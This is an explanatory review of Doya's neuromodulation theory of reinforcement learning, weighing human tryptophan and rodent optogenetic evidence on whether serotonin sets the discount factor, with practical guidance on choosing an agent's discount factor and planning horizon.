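# What neuromodulation theory suggests about controlling discounting and exploration in reinforcement-learning agents

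## Reinforcement learning, neuromodulators and the proposal that links them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Before learning starts, someone has to choose a few numbers that control how fast the program revises its estimates, how much weight it gives to distant rewards, and how often it tries something other than the action it currently rates best. Animals face the same trade-offs but have nobody to choose for them, and neuromodulation theory is an attempt to explain how they manage. In the best-known version, which the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 and developed in 2002, four chemicals that the brain releases over wide areas control learning, and each corresponds to one symbol in the standard equations of reinforcement learning.

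Neuroscientists can test the proposal as an account of the brain. Engineers can use it to find ways of setting an agent's parameters, and it may help them even where it is wrong about the brain. Both groups need the equations first, because the theory is a set of claims about the symbols in them.

### Agents, rewards and values

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, which may be zero or negative) and arrives in a new state. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) illustrates this with a rat in a maze. The rat's state is the set of sensory cues at its current position, its actions are the directions it can take, and its reward is the food. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The rat may not discover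 a wrong turn until it reaches a dead end many steps later, and it then has to work out which turn was the mistake.

One solution is to learn how good each state is. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

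Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, r₁ is the next reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Ten steps of delay cut a reward to about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9, but only to about 90% at γ = 0.99. The effective horizon, a common rule of thumb equal to 1/(1−γ), is 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with discount factor γ values the future exactly as if it did not discount but had a probability of 1−γ of dying at every step.

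An agent cannot wait for all its future rewards to come in before it corrects an estimate. Fortunately it need not, because the values of successive states have to agree with each other. On average, the value of the present state should equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Any mismatch is the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state in which the agent has just arrived. (Much of the literature calls δ the temporal-difference error, or TD error, because it compares predictions made at two successive times.) The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

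V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent adds to its estimate. Suppose the agent values its present state at 2, takes a step, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state that it values at 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5, and the new value of the first state is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. If the same thing happens again, the error is 3.15 and the value rises to 2.665. Each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 5.5, so after ten visits the estimate is about 4.3. With α = 1 the estimate would jump to 5.5 at once, which works well if the step always has the same outcome but badly if that outcome was a fluke.

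The error δ depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is lowered to 0.2 and the rest of the example stays the same, δ becomes 1 + 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 0, so the agent learns nothing from the same event.

What remains is the choice of actions. For this the agent usually keeps an action value Q(s, a), the return it expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. It could always take the action with the highest Q, but then it would never find out whether its low estimates for the other actions are right. The softmax rule turns the estimates into probabilities instead:

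P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β is the inverse temperature, a name that Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, traces to an analogy with thermodynamics. Take two actions with estimated values 1 and 2. At β = 0 the agent picks each half the time; at β = 1 it picks the better one 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%.

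The agent learns the values V and Q. The numbers α, β and γ control how it learns and chooses, so they are called meta-parameters, or hyperparameters by many engineers. The error δ is a signal that the agent computes afresh at every step, so it belongs to neither group.

People mostly set meta-parameters by hand. Schweighofer and Doya describe the usual schedules, in which α decays as the inverse of time and β rises linearly, and object that these cannot cope with a changing environment. Two decades later, *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) reported that designers still relied on heuristics or on computationally demanding grid searches, which try many combinations of settings, keep the best, and must be repeated for each new task.

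### Four chemicals with a wide reach

Ordinary neurotransmitters carry signals from one cell to the next, while neuromodulators spread over large areas of the brain and have more general effects, according to the Picower Institute at MIT. These effects go beyond exciting or inhibiting the receiving cell and occur over various time scales (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021, *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*). The four neuromodulators relevant here are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage) and acetylcholine.

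Neuromodulators come from small pools of neurons, numbering in the thousands in rodents and the tens of thousands in humans (Avery and Krichmar, 2017, *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*). These neurons sit in small clusters, called nuclei, and their fibres reach broad areas of the central nervous system. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, lists the main sources. Dopamine comes from the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta, both in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Serotonin comes from the raphe nuclei, along the brainstem's midline, and noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus, also in the brainstem. Acetylcholine comes from the septum and the nucleus of Meynert, both in the basal forebrain, and from the pedunculopontine nucleus in the brainstem.

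These cells have two kinds of activity. Phasic activity consists of brief bursts or dips that follow particular events; Schultz notes in *What does dopamine do?* that the dopamine response resembling a prediction error lasts less than a second. Tonic activity is the slow background level. The evidence suggests that the two differ in their effects as well as their duration. Avery and Krichmar report that in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps to select actions, phasic dopamine acts preferentially on one type of receptor while tonic dopamine probably acts on another, though newer findings have blurred that division. For noradrenaline, researchers have linked phasic bursts in the locus coeruleus to picking the best response, and high tonic activity to trying inferior ones. A claim about the effect of "more noradrenaline" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the increase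 is phasic or tonic.

### Why dopamine firing looked like a prediction error

Researchers knew that dopamine was involved in reward well before anyone connected it with an equation. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its action. Rats press a bar to stimulate the pathways it uses, often in preference to food or sex, and animals given drugs that block its receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food. The connection with δ came from recordings of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys, which Schultz and colleagues compared with a temporal-difference model in 1997.

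In the key task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons now fired the burst after the light and did not respond to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due.

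The equation for δ gives the same pattern. In this example, the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. Before training, all values are zero, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the states between light and juice have a value of 1, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The unpredicted light moves the monkey from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, which produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

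This pattern shows that the signal does more than mark pleasant events, and its timing is further evidence. When experimenters delivered a fully predicted drop of juice half a second early or late, the burst at the juice came back. Late delivery also produced a dip at the usual time, but early delivery did not, as if the early drop had cancelled the prediction. The model also predicts that if one light regularly precedes a second light, which precedes juice, the burst should move all the way back to the first light, and leaving out the second should cause a dip when it would have appeared.

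The neurons also seemed to send a single number for "better or worse than expected" to large parts of the brain. They responded much alike, with between 55% and 80% of them showing each type of response, and their bursts did not distinguish a morsel of apple from a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues noted that an agent with only this number might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They also noted that the neurons mostly did not respond to unpleasant events such as a puff of air to the hand. The proposal that dopamine signals δ is nonetheless the best-supported link between a neuromodulator and reinforcement learning, even though later work has added novelty, movement and motivation to what dopamine neurons respond to or affect.

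### Doya's proposal

If one of these diffuse systems carries one term of the learning equations, the others may carry the rest. Doya first proposed this in a short conference abstract, *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999). His 2002 paper, *Metalearning and Neuromodulation*, gives the full proposal and is the one people usually cite. It makes four assignments of systems to terms.

| Neuromodulator | Quantity in the proposal | What a higher level should do |
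|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | Raise the estimated value of what came just before |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Give distant rewards more weight |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Tilt choice more strongly towards the best-valued action |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Make each error change the estimates more |

Doya started from a practical problem. Learning robots needed a human expert to tune them, usually by trial and error, so most of them worked only in the laboratory. Even very primitive animals, however, adjust to unfamiliar surroundings, so brains must have some way of adjusting their own meta-parameters. The neuromodulators were good candidates on anatomical grounds. A few thousand cells whose fibres reach most of the brain are better suited to broadcasting one value everywhere than to adjusting each connection separately, and the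 equations of reinforcement learning contain just a few such global values.

This neat fit is easy to overrate. Once dopamine is tied to δ, the three remaining symbols can be assigned to the three remaining chemicals in six ways, and the argument from wide projections gives no reason to prefer any of them. The specific pairings therefore have to rest on what each chemical does to behaviour and to neurons. For acetylcholine, there was evidence that it affects how readily connections between neurons change, and that it shifts the balance between storing old memories and taking in new information. The case for noradrenaline is weaker. Lee and colleagues observe that Doya argued from phasic activity, which goes with focused, consistent choice and so with a high β. They start from tonic activity instead and have to reverse the relation, so that more noradrenaline means a lower β. Other modellers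 have assigned the learning rate to serotonin or noradrenaline instead of acetylcholine. The serotonin claim has been tested directly in rats, mice and people, and by 2021 Doya and colleagues had themselves moved to the broader idea that serotonin signals the availability of time and resources.

Doya offered the proposal as a set of hypotheses to compare with data, so none of this makes it a failure. Doya expected it to yield predictions about what neuromodulators do to learning, how the environment affects them, and the proper balance between them. For example, the equations suggest that an animal with more serotonin should wait longer for a larger, later reward, and that an animal with more acetylcholine should be influenced more by its latest few outcomes. The balance between chemicals gives a subtler test. Because γ is part of the formula for δ, a change in serotonin should alter the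 dopamine response to the same event, just as lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.2 eliminated the error in the worked example. A chemical that only rises and falls with patient behaviour, without controlling it, need not have that effect.

The proposal also concerns how the brain controls its settings, not how it finds good ones. Even if serotonin sets γ, what sets serotonin remains open. Lee and colleagues split the design of a brain-inspired agent into four parts: which setting the neuromodulator governs, what quantity it tracks, how an artificial agent could measure that quantity, and what formula turns the measurement into a setting. Doya's mapping addresses only the first. They found so little agreement about what serotonin tracks that they left it out of their agent. They call the mapping arguably the most influential of its kind and "potentially overly simplistic", and both descriptions seem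 fair.

### What a designer has to decide

Anyone building a reinforcement-learning agent has to make the same decisions, such as how far ahead the agent should look, whether or not the biology is correct. OIST's simple rule is to set γ to 1 − 1/n when the goal is about n steps away, which gives 0.95 for a goal 20 steps away. A lower value makes the agent impulsive. A much higher value slows learning and, in a very noisy environment, makes the agent try to predict the unpredictable.

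The best learning rate, α, depends on how long experience stays valid. To average over roughly the last N outcomes, α should be about 1/N, so the worked example's value of 0.1 averages over about ten outcomes. In an environment that never changes, α should start high and shrink as the inverse of the number of experiences, but this schedule leaves the agent almost unable to learn if the environment changes later.

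Exploration raises a similar problem. An agent gains little from trying inferior actions in a familiar and reliable environment, but Doya's 2008 review argues that it should explore more and learn faster when it has evidence that the environment has changed. Because the same event calls for adjusting both α and β, tuning them separately is awkward.

None of the four symbols represents attitude to risk. Because V is an average, the basic agent is indifferent between a sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing, unless its designer builds in a different attitude. Doya attributes caution and boldness to how the agent values amounts or probabilities. For instance, if a reward of size r is worth r/(r + 10), the sure 5 scores 0.33 and the gamble 0.25, so the agent takes the sure reward.

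The last decision is whether any of these settings should change while the agent learns and, if so, whether they should follow a fixed schedule or respond to what happens to the agent. Neuromodulators are thought to adjust such settings in response to events in animals, but doing this in an artificial agent can add more parameters to set. Schweighofer and Doya's adaptive method for tuning three meta-parameters introduced five new ones, and they asked whether those would need a learning algorithm of their own.

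## Testing the claim that serotonin sets the discount factor

If serotonin sets the discount factor γ, altering serotonin should change how an animal chooses between a small early reward and a large late one, without changing its learning rate or the randomness of its choices. Researchers have tested this in people, mostly by changing their diet, and in rodents, mostly by activating serotonin neurons with light while the animal waits for food.

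These experiments measure different things. When a person chooses a small early reward over a larger later one, a low γ is the obvious explanation. A mouse that stops waiting may have a low γ, but it may also have concluded that the food is not coming, or it may find holding still unpleasant. Much of the disagreement about serotonin is over which of these explanations fits the waiting data.

### Choices between early and late rewards in people

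Tanaka, Doya and colleagues first looked for brain areas that track near and distant rewards, without manipulating serotonin, in *Prediction of Immediate and Future Rewards Differentially Recruits Cortico-Basal Ganglia Loops* (2004). *Functional Model of Serotonin in Human Reward System Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka, 2006) describes the experiment in detail. Twenty volunteers, 18 of them men, pressed one of two buttons whenever a figure appeared, while functional MRI measured blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Each press brought a gain or a loss and determined which of three figures came next. In the short condition, the best policy was to take a gain of about 20 yen at every press. In the long condition, it was to accept two losses of about 20 yen to reach a gain of about 100. Both policies earned 60 yen per full cycle, so the conditions differed only in how far ahead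 the volunteers had to look.

For each of six values of γ, the group calculated the value V at every step from each volunteer's choices and rewards. They looked for brain areas where the scanner signal rose and fell with V. In the lower front part of the striatum, the signal followed V calculated with a small γ, and in the upper rear part it followed V calculated with a large γ. The dorsal raphe, which sends dense serotonin fibres to the forebrain, became active in the long condition.

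This suggested that the brain might predict rewards over several horizons at once, and that serotonin might determine which prediction guides the choice. Tanaka points out that an animal built this way could change its horizon without learning a new set of values, and the later discovery of dopamine neurons with different discount factors makes the idea more plausible. However, the striatal map has no fixed scale in seconds. When Tanaka compared it with the map from a second experiment with much shorter steps, the two lined up by γ per step rather than by real time.

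The second experiment did manipulate serotonin. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food, and volunteers who fast and then drink a mixture of other amino acids have much less tryptophan in their blood a few hours later. Researchers assume that brain serotonin also falls. In *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards in the Ventral*, Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues (2007) gave twelve men three drinks on separate days: one with no tryptophan, one with a standard amount, and one with about four and a half times that amount. Six hours after each drink, the men chose repeatedly between 0.8 ml of a soft drink after a short delay and 3.2 ml after a longer one. In half of the sessions, the small reward took roughly 4 to 11 seconds to arrive and the large one 15 to 30.

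On the day without tryptophan, striatal activity tracked only the values calculated with γ between 0.6 and 0.8, in the lower striatum. On the high-tryptophan day, it tracked only the values calculated with γ between 0.9 and 0.99, in the upper striatum. With steps of 2.5 seconds, the effective horizon is about 6 seconds for γ = 0.6 and about 250 seconds for γ = 0.99. Doya's proposal predicts this shift, but it also predicts a change in the men's choices, which did not occur.

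That is a serious exception, because a setting that governs how people value delayed rewards should affect their choices. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that brain scans detect effects too small to show in behaviour. They may be right, but the scan results were not overwhelming. The main trends across the three drinks reached P = 0.02 and P = 0.01, on one-tailed tests in twelve people.

Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues (2008), in *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans*, also compared healthy volunteers at low, normal and high tryptophan, but used a task in which people had to keep updating their estimates of delayed rewards to maximise their total gain. With low serotonin, the volunteers chose the small reward more often, and their fitted discount rate was steeper than in either of the other conditions. The fitted learning speed and choice variability, the counterparts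 of α and β, did not differ significantly. This is therefore the best human evidence for Doya's specific pairing of serotonin with γ.

Other studies have found no effect on discounting. In *Serotonin depletion induces ‘waiting impulsivity’ on the human four-choice serial reaction time*, tryptophan depletion did not change volunteers' answers to a questionnaire about delayed rewards, although it did make them more impulsive in a task that tests the ability to hold back a response. These volunteers did not have to wait through the delays in the questionnaire, whereas Schweighofer's volunteers experienced theirs, so the results need not conflict. But if serotonin matters only when people have to wait, it may affect waiting itself rather than γ.

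Low serotonin could also make people look impatient by interfering with learning. Many agents keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets a late outcome adjust the value of an earlier choice. If the trace fades too fast, choices whose rewards come late get too little credit at first, and the agent seems short-sighted even though its γ is unchanged. Tanaka's thesis reports an experiment in which volunteers had to work out which of their earlier choices had caused a delayed gain or loss. The trace that best fitted their behaviour faded faster at low serotonin than at high. An artificial agent can likewise seem impatient because of a low γ or a short trace, and raising γ is the wrong fix if the trace is too short.

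### Waiting for food in rats and mice

The case for serotonin's role in waiting began with measurements in rats. In *Activation of the central serotonergic system in response to delayed but not omitted rewards*, serotonin release rose when rats had to wait up to 4 seconds for a reward, while dopamine release did not change significantly. *The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity*, a review by the same laboratory, adds recordings from single neurons in the dorsal raphe. About 79% of the presumed serotonin neurons fired steadily during the wait. Firing rose while the rats waited and stopped before they gave up. The drop before quitting is hard to reconcile with a discount factor that should stay constant from one trial to the next. The firing looks more like a running estimate of whether the wait is still worthwhile.

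To test whether the firing causes the patience, Doya's group used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. They bred mice whose serotonin neurons carry a light-sensitive molecule and implanted an optical fibre above the dorsal raphe, as OIST's *Fed Up with Waiting?* describes. In this first experiment, in 2014, stimulation made the mice wait about 30% longer before they gave up. Stimulation early in the wait had no effect, which counts against the idea that serotonin merely makes time seem to pass faster. *Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Promotes Waiting but Is Not Reinforcing* (Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen, 2015) also reports longer waiting, from a different laboratory. The mice in that study neither sought nor avoided the stimulation itself, so they were not waiting longer in order to receive it.

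The most informative experiment is the follow-up by Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018), in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*. They used seven mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons, not all of them in every test, and five ordinary mice as controls. After a tone, a mouse had to hold its nose in a food port until a pellet arrived. On some trials no pellet came, and the experimenters measured how long the mouse stayed. They varied the probability, amount and timing of the food. The light made no difference in the controls they tested.

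| Chance of food | Pellets | Delay until food (s) | Mice | Wait without stimulation (s) | Wait with stimulation (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6.95 | 7.89 | 1.13 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7.84 | 8.89 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6.04 | 6.19 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6.60 | 6.85 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5.69 | 5.67 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.20 | 6.19 | 1.00 |
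| 75% | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11.00 | 12.23 | 1.12 |
| 75% | 1 | 4, 6 or 8 | 6 | 12.26 | 14.48 | 1.19 |
| 75% | 1 | 2, 6 or 10 | 6 | 13.51 | 18.05 | 1.34 |
| 75% | 1 | 10 | 4 | 17.55 | 19.40 | 1.11 |

Stimulation lengthened waiting when food was likely but not when it was unlikely, and the amount of food did not change the effect. Three pellets at 25% and one pellet at 75% are worth the same on average, yet stimulation lengthened waiting only in the second case. With food at 75%, the effect roughly tripled when the mouse could not predict when the pellet would come. The results at 50% are the weakest because they come from only three mice and just miss statistical significance, so the effect there may be small rather than absent.

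### Why a higher γ explains these results badly

If one time step is one second, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the value of a reward 3 seconds away by 18% and of a reward 10 seconds away by 72%, whatever the reward's size or probability. So if stimulation raised γ, it should increase the value of likely and unlikely pellets by the same proportion, and it should have the largest effect when the delay is long. But the effect disappeared when the probability of reward was 25%, and it stayed between 11% and 13% for fixed delays of 3, 6 and 10 seconds.

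The measurements also come from trials without food, and with fixed delays the mice stayed, on average, well past the time when food was due. By then a mouse has to judge whether the food is coming at all, and γ has little bearing on that. A higher γ could explain some of the timing effect, since a mouse that has already waited 6 seconds may have another 4 to go, but it can't explain the effect of probability. Miyazaki and colleagues, who include Doya, acknowledge that a simple discounting account doesn't easily explain these results.

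Their alternative is that stimulation makes the mouse more confident that food is coming. In their model the mouse starts each trial with a probability p that it will be fed, and it has a rough idea of when, represented by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As time passes without food, the mouse grows more doubtful, and eventually it leaves. Let S(t) be the probability that a pellet which is on its way would still not have arrived by time t. By Bayes' rule, the probability that food is still coming is

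P(food coming | none by t) = pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that the mouse leaves when this falls below 30%. (In the model, quitting is partly random.) If p is 0.75, the mouse leaves 1.07σ after the expected time μ. If stimulation raises p to 0.95, as in one of the group's simulations, it leaves 2.00σ after μ. The extra wait is 0.94σ, which is about 1 second if σ is 1 second and nearly 3 seconds if σ is 3 seconds. The extra wait depends on σ but not on the mean delay μ, so it grows when the possible delivery times are more spread out. Moving a fixed delivery time later does not lengthen it unless the mouse also becomes less sure of the timing. The second half of the table shows much the same pattern.

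The model's success with reward probability is less impressive, because Miyazaki and colleagues built that result into the model. They assumed a formula in which stimulation raises a 75% probability to 89% but a 25% probability only to 30%. They describe several of their assumptions as arbitrary.

Stimulation might instead make mice mind waiting less, which would explain the timing results just as well. A mouse that minds waiting less will stay until it thinks reward is less likely. In the example above, if p stays at 0.75 but the mouse waits until its estimated probability of reward has fallen to about 6%, it leaves at the same time as the mouse whose p rose to 0.95. We therefore can't tell from leaving times alone whether stimulation made the mouse more confident of reward or more willing to wait.

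### Waiting, working and choosing

A change in γ should affect any behavior with a delayed reward, whether the animal has to wait or work for it. An older theory is that serotonin suppresses action, which would also make a mouse wait longer. Experiments in which mice have to keep moving to get the reward can distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Activation of serotonin neurons promotes active persistence in a probabilistic foraging task* (Lottem, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), mice poked their noses repeatedly into a site that could run out of reward and decided when to move on to the next one. Stimulating serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe made the mice keep trying for longer before leaving. This contradicts the idea that serotonin only holds behaviour back. Either a higher γ or greater confidence in reward could explain the added persistence.

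Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) obtained a different result with a lever in *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions*. When their light-sensitive serotonin neurons were stimulated, eight mice waited longer for food but did not press a lever longer or more often for it. A finer statistical analysis found slightly fewer and slower presses. Silencing the neurons shortened waiting in five mice and did not change how long or how often six others pressed the lever. Without stimulation, mice in the first group kept pressing for about 49 seconds when no food came but waited only 15, so if serotonin set γ, changing its activity should have affected pressing more than waiting.

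The lever result is also hard to reconcile with the confidence account. Food was available on about four trials in five, and the required number of presses varied unpredictably between 8 and 64, so greater confidence should have helped most under these conditions. Taira's data suggest an effect specific to waiting, but Lottem's data are evidence against that. The tasks differ in the action required and in how a mouse learns that no more food is coming, and it is unclear which difference matters.

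The best rodent evidence that serotonin sets the discount factor, γ, comes from choice experiments. Doya and colleagues cite one in which silencing dorsal raphe serotonin neurons at the moment of decision made animals choose more impulsively, while activating them made animals choose less impulsively. Activating only the serotonin fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, also shifted choices toward the larger, later reward. However, stimulating the same target had no effect in a waiting task run by Doya's own group.

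Results differ in the frontal cortex, where stimulating serotonin fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex prolonged waiting almost as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe itself. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* reports that stimulating the fibres in the medial prefrontal cortex of five mice lengthened waiting by 12% when food came after 2, 6 or 10 seconds and by 7% when it came after 4, 6 or 8. Stimulation there had no significant effect when the delay was fixed. Serotonin may therefore influence discounting in one part of the brain and the decision to keep waiting in another, which undercuts the idea that it sends a single value to the whole brain.

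### Serotonin as a forecast of value

Another possibility is that serotonin neurons signal how good the near future looks and don't set any parameter. *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system* (Harkin, Grossman and colleagues, Nature, 2025) develops this idea to explain why serotonin neurons respond to both rewards and punishments, and why surprise strengthens their response to rewards but not to punishments.

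The explanation starts from the assumption that serotonin neurons receive the value V as their input. These neurons adapt, which means that their response to a steady input fades. A simple way to write this is to subtract a fraction c of the input's recent average, M:

output = V − cM

The output is high while V is rising, because M lags behind V, and it settles at a lower level once V is steady and M catches up. For slow changes, the output is proportional to V plus a multiple of V's rate of change. The code is called prospective because this sum is a standard way to estimate what V will be a short time later.

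If c = 0.5 and output is measured relative to the neuron's resting rate, an unexpected reward produces an output of 1, because V rises from 0 to 1 while M is still 0. If a cue has already raised V, and M has climbed to 0.7 by the time the reward arrives, the output is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The response is therefore larger when the reward is unexpected. During a punishment, V is negative. When the punishment ends, V returns to 0 while M is still at, say, −0.8, so the output is 0 − 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.4. The neurons respond to the relief, which is about the same whether or not the animal expected the punishment.

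Harkin and colleagues report that their model predicts the recorded population activity of serotonin neurons better than earlier theories do. It also fits the rat recordings, in which firing was high while the animal waited for an expected reward and fell before it gave up. In this account, V already includes discounting by γ before the signal reaches the serotonin neurons, so serotonin carries a discounted value but does not set γ.

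This does not rule out the causal claim, which concerns how serotonin affects other cells rather than what makes serotonin neurons fire. Artificial stimulation might falsely signal that prospects are good, an explanation close to the confidence account. A sharper test would measure whether changing serotonin alters the dopamine response to the same event, as Doya predicted, but the waiting and foraging experiments measured only behaviour.

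### Which version of the claim survives

The broadest evidence on people comes from *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of 68 dopamine and 39 serotonin studies in healthy volunteers. It reports each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between drug and placebo divided by the typical spread between people. Raising serotonin reduced discounting by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.67). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with raised serotonin would discount less than a randomly chosen person on placebo about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if serotonin had no effect.

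Dopamine also reduced discounting, by 0.08 (interval 0.01 to 0.14), so serotonin is not the only neuromodulator that affects patience. The serotonin estimate is larger, but its interval is wide and covers almost all of the dopamine interval, and few studies have compared the two chemicals directly. The meta-analysis suggests that dopamine may make rewards seem larger, while serotonin may make drawbacks such as delay and effort seem smaller. All the serotonin studies of discounting used delays, so their results fit a change in γ but cannot show whether serotonin also makes effort less of a deterrent.

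Most of the serotonin studies lowered serotonin by depleting tryptophan, rather than raising it. Mkrtchian and colleagues reversed the sign of those results on the assumption that raising and lowering serotonin have opposite effects. The studies mostly show that people with less serotonin discount more steeply, which is weaker evidence that raising serotonin above normal would make people more patient. The pooled studies also generally had a high risk of bias in how they assigned people to groups.

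In the same analysis, serotonin improved learning from punishment by 0.32 but had no clear effect on learning from reward. Changing γ alone would not produce that difference, because γ applies equally to future gains and losses. Doya and colleagues later proposed that serotonin signals available time and resources, in which case slower discounting is one of many effects, along with slower learning and safer choices.

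The evidence supports only a modest version of the original claim. Lowering serotonin makes people somewhat less willing to wait for a larger reward, and in rodents the activity of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons helps to sustain waiting, at least when food is likely. The stronger claim, that serotonin is the brain's γ, cannot explain the effect of reward probability in mice or the difference between waiting and lever pressing, and it does not easily explain effects that depend on where in the brain the serotonin is released.

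An artificial agent may abandon a task too early because its γ is too low, but these experiments suggest that it may also be underestimating the chance of success or expecting the reward sooner than it can arrive. It makes sense to check those estimates first, because raising γ alters the value of every state the agent knows, whereas correcting an estimate of success or timing changes behaviour only where that estimate was wrong. The experiments don't provide a value or formula for γ.

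## Choosing how far ahead an agent looks

The task usually gives a reasonable first value for γ. If a typical decision comes n steps before the reward that depends on it, OIST's rule sets γ = 1 − 1/n. A reward n steps away then keeps roughly 37% of its weight, since (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is close to 1/e unless n is very small.

Whether 37% is enough depends on what else the agent could have. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 100 steps. At γ = 0.95 the later reward is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.06, so the agent takes the 1. At γ = 0.99, which is what the rule gives for n = 100, the later reward is worth 3.66 and the agent waits. The preference flips where 10γ¹⁰⁰ = 1, at γ ≈ 0.977. In general, an agent will wait d steps for a reward b, and pass up a smaller reward a now, if

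γ > (a/b)^(1/d)

If the later reward were 2 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.993, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would take the tempting reward of 1. The rule is safe only when the later reward is more than about 2.7 times the tempting one.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), sets how quickly the value of future rewards fades, but rewards beyond it still count. For example, an agent will pass up an immediate reward for one ten times as large 100 steps later once γ exceeds about 0.977, where the effective horizon is only 44 steps. Because the horizon is measured in steps, its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of about 10 seconds. If its designer halves the length of a step, γ has to rise to √0.99, or about 0.995, to keep the same horizon in seconds.

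After making a first guess, the designer should search by horizon, because equal steps in γ can change the horizon by very different amounts. Moving γ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon, while moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly changes it. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) tested horizons of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 steps, plus no discounting, in small grid worlds. When the agent had to gather 40 scattered items within 5,000 steps, horizons of 16 and 32 did best. When it had to reach one distant goal, anything from 32 to 512 worked. So the n in the rule is the distance to the rewards that a decision affects, which may be far shorter than the episode. The designer should compare settings by total reward, or whatever else they care about, because discounted returns at different values of γ are on different scales.

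### What a high γ costs

If foresight were free, a designer could set γ to 0.999 and leave it there. Some of the costs follow from the equations alone.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Present worth of 10 after 100 steps | Sweeps to cut an error to 1% | Noise in the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0003 | 44 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.06 | 90 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.66 | 458 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.05 | 4,603 | 22.4 |

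The sweeps are for an ideal learner that corrects every state at once with α = 1. Each correction uses γ times another estimate, so in the worst case each sweep leaves a fraction γ of the error. The last column gives the standard deviation of the return, 1/√(1−γ²), when each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. As γ rises, the benefit of a single good action often stays the same size because its effects soon fade. The agent then has to detect that benefit amid the noise of many later rewards that the action did not affect.

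Looking far ahead can also lead a planning agent to a worse policy, which is less obvious. Such an agent builds a model of its environment from data and computes the policy that would be best if the model were accurate. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguished the γ used to evaluate the policy, which the task fixes, from the γ used in planning, which the designer can choose. They showed that planning with a lower γ can produce a better policy even when that policy is evaluated with the higher γ.

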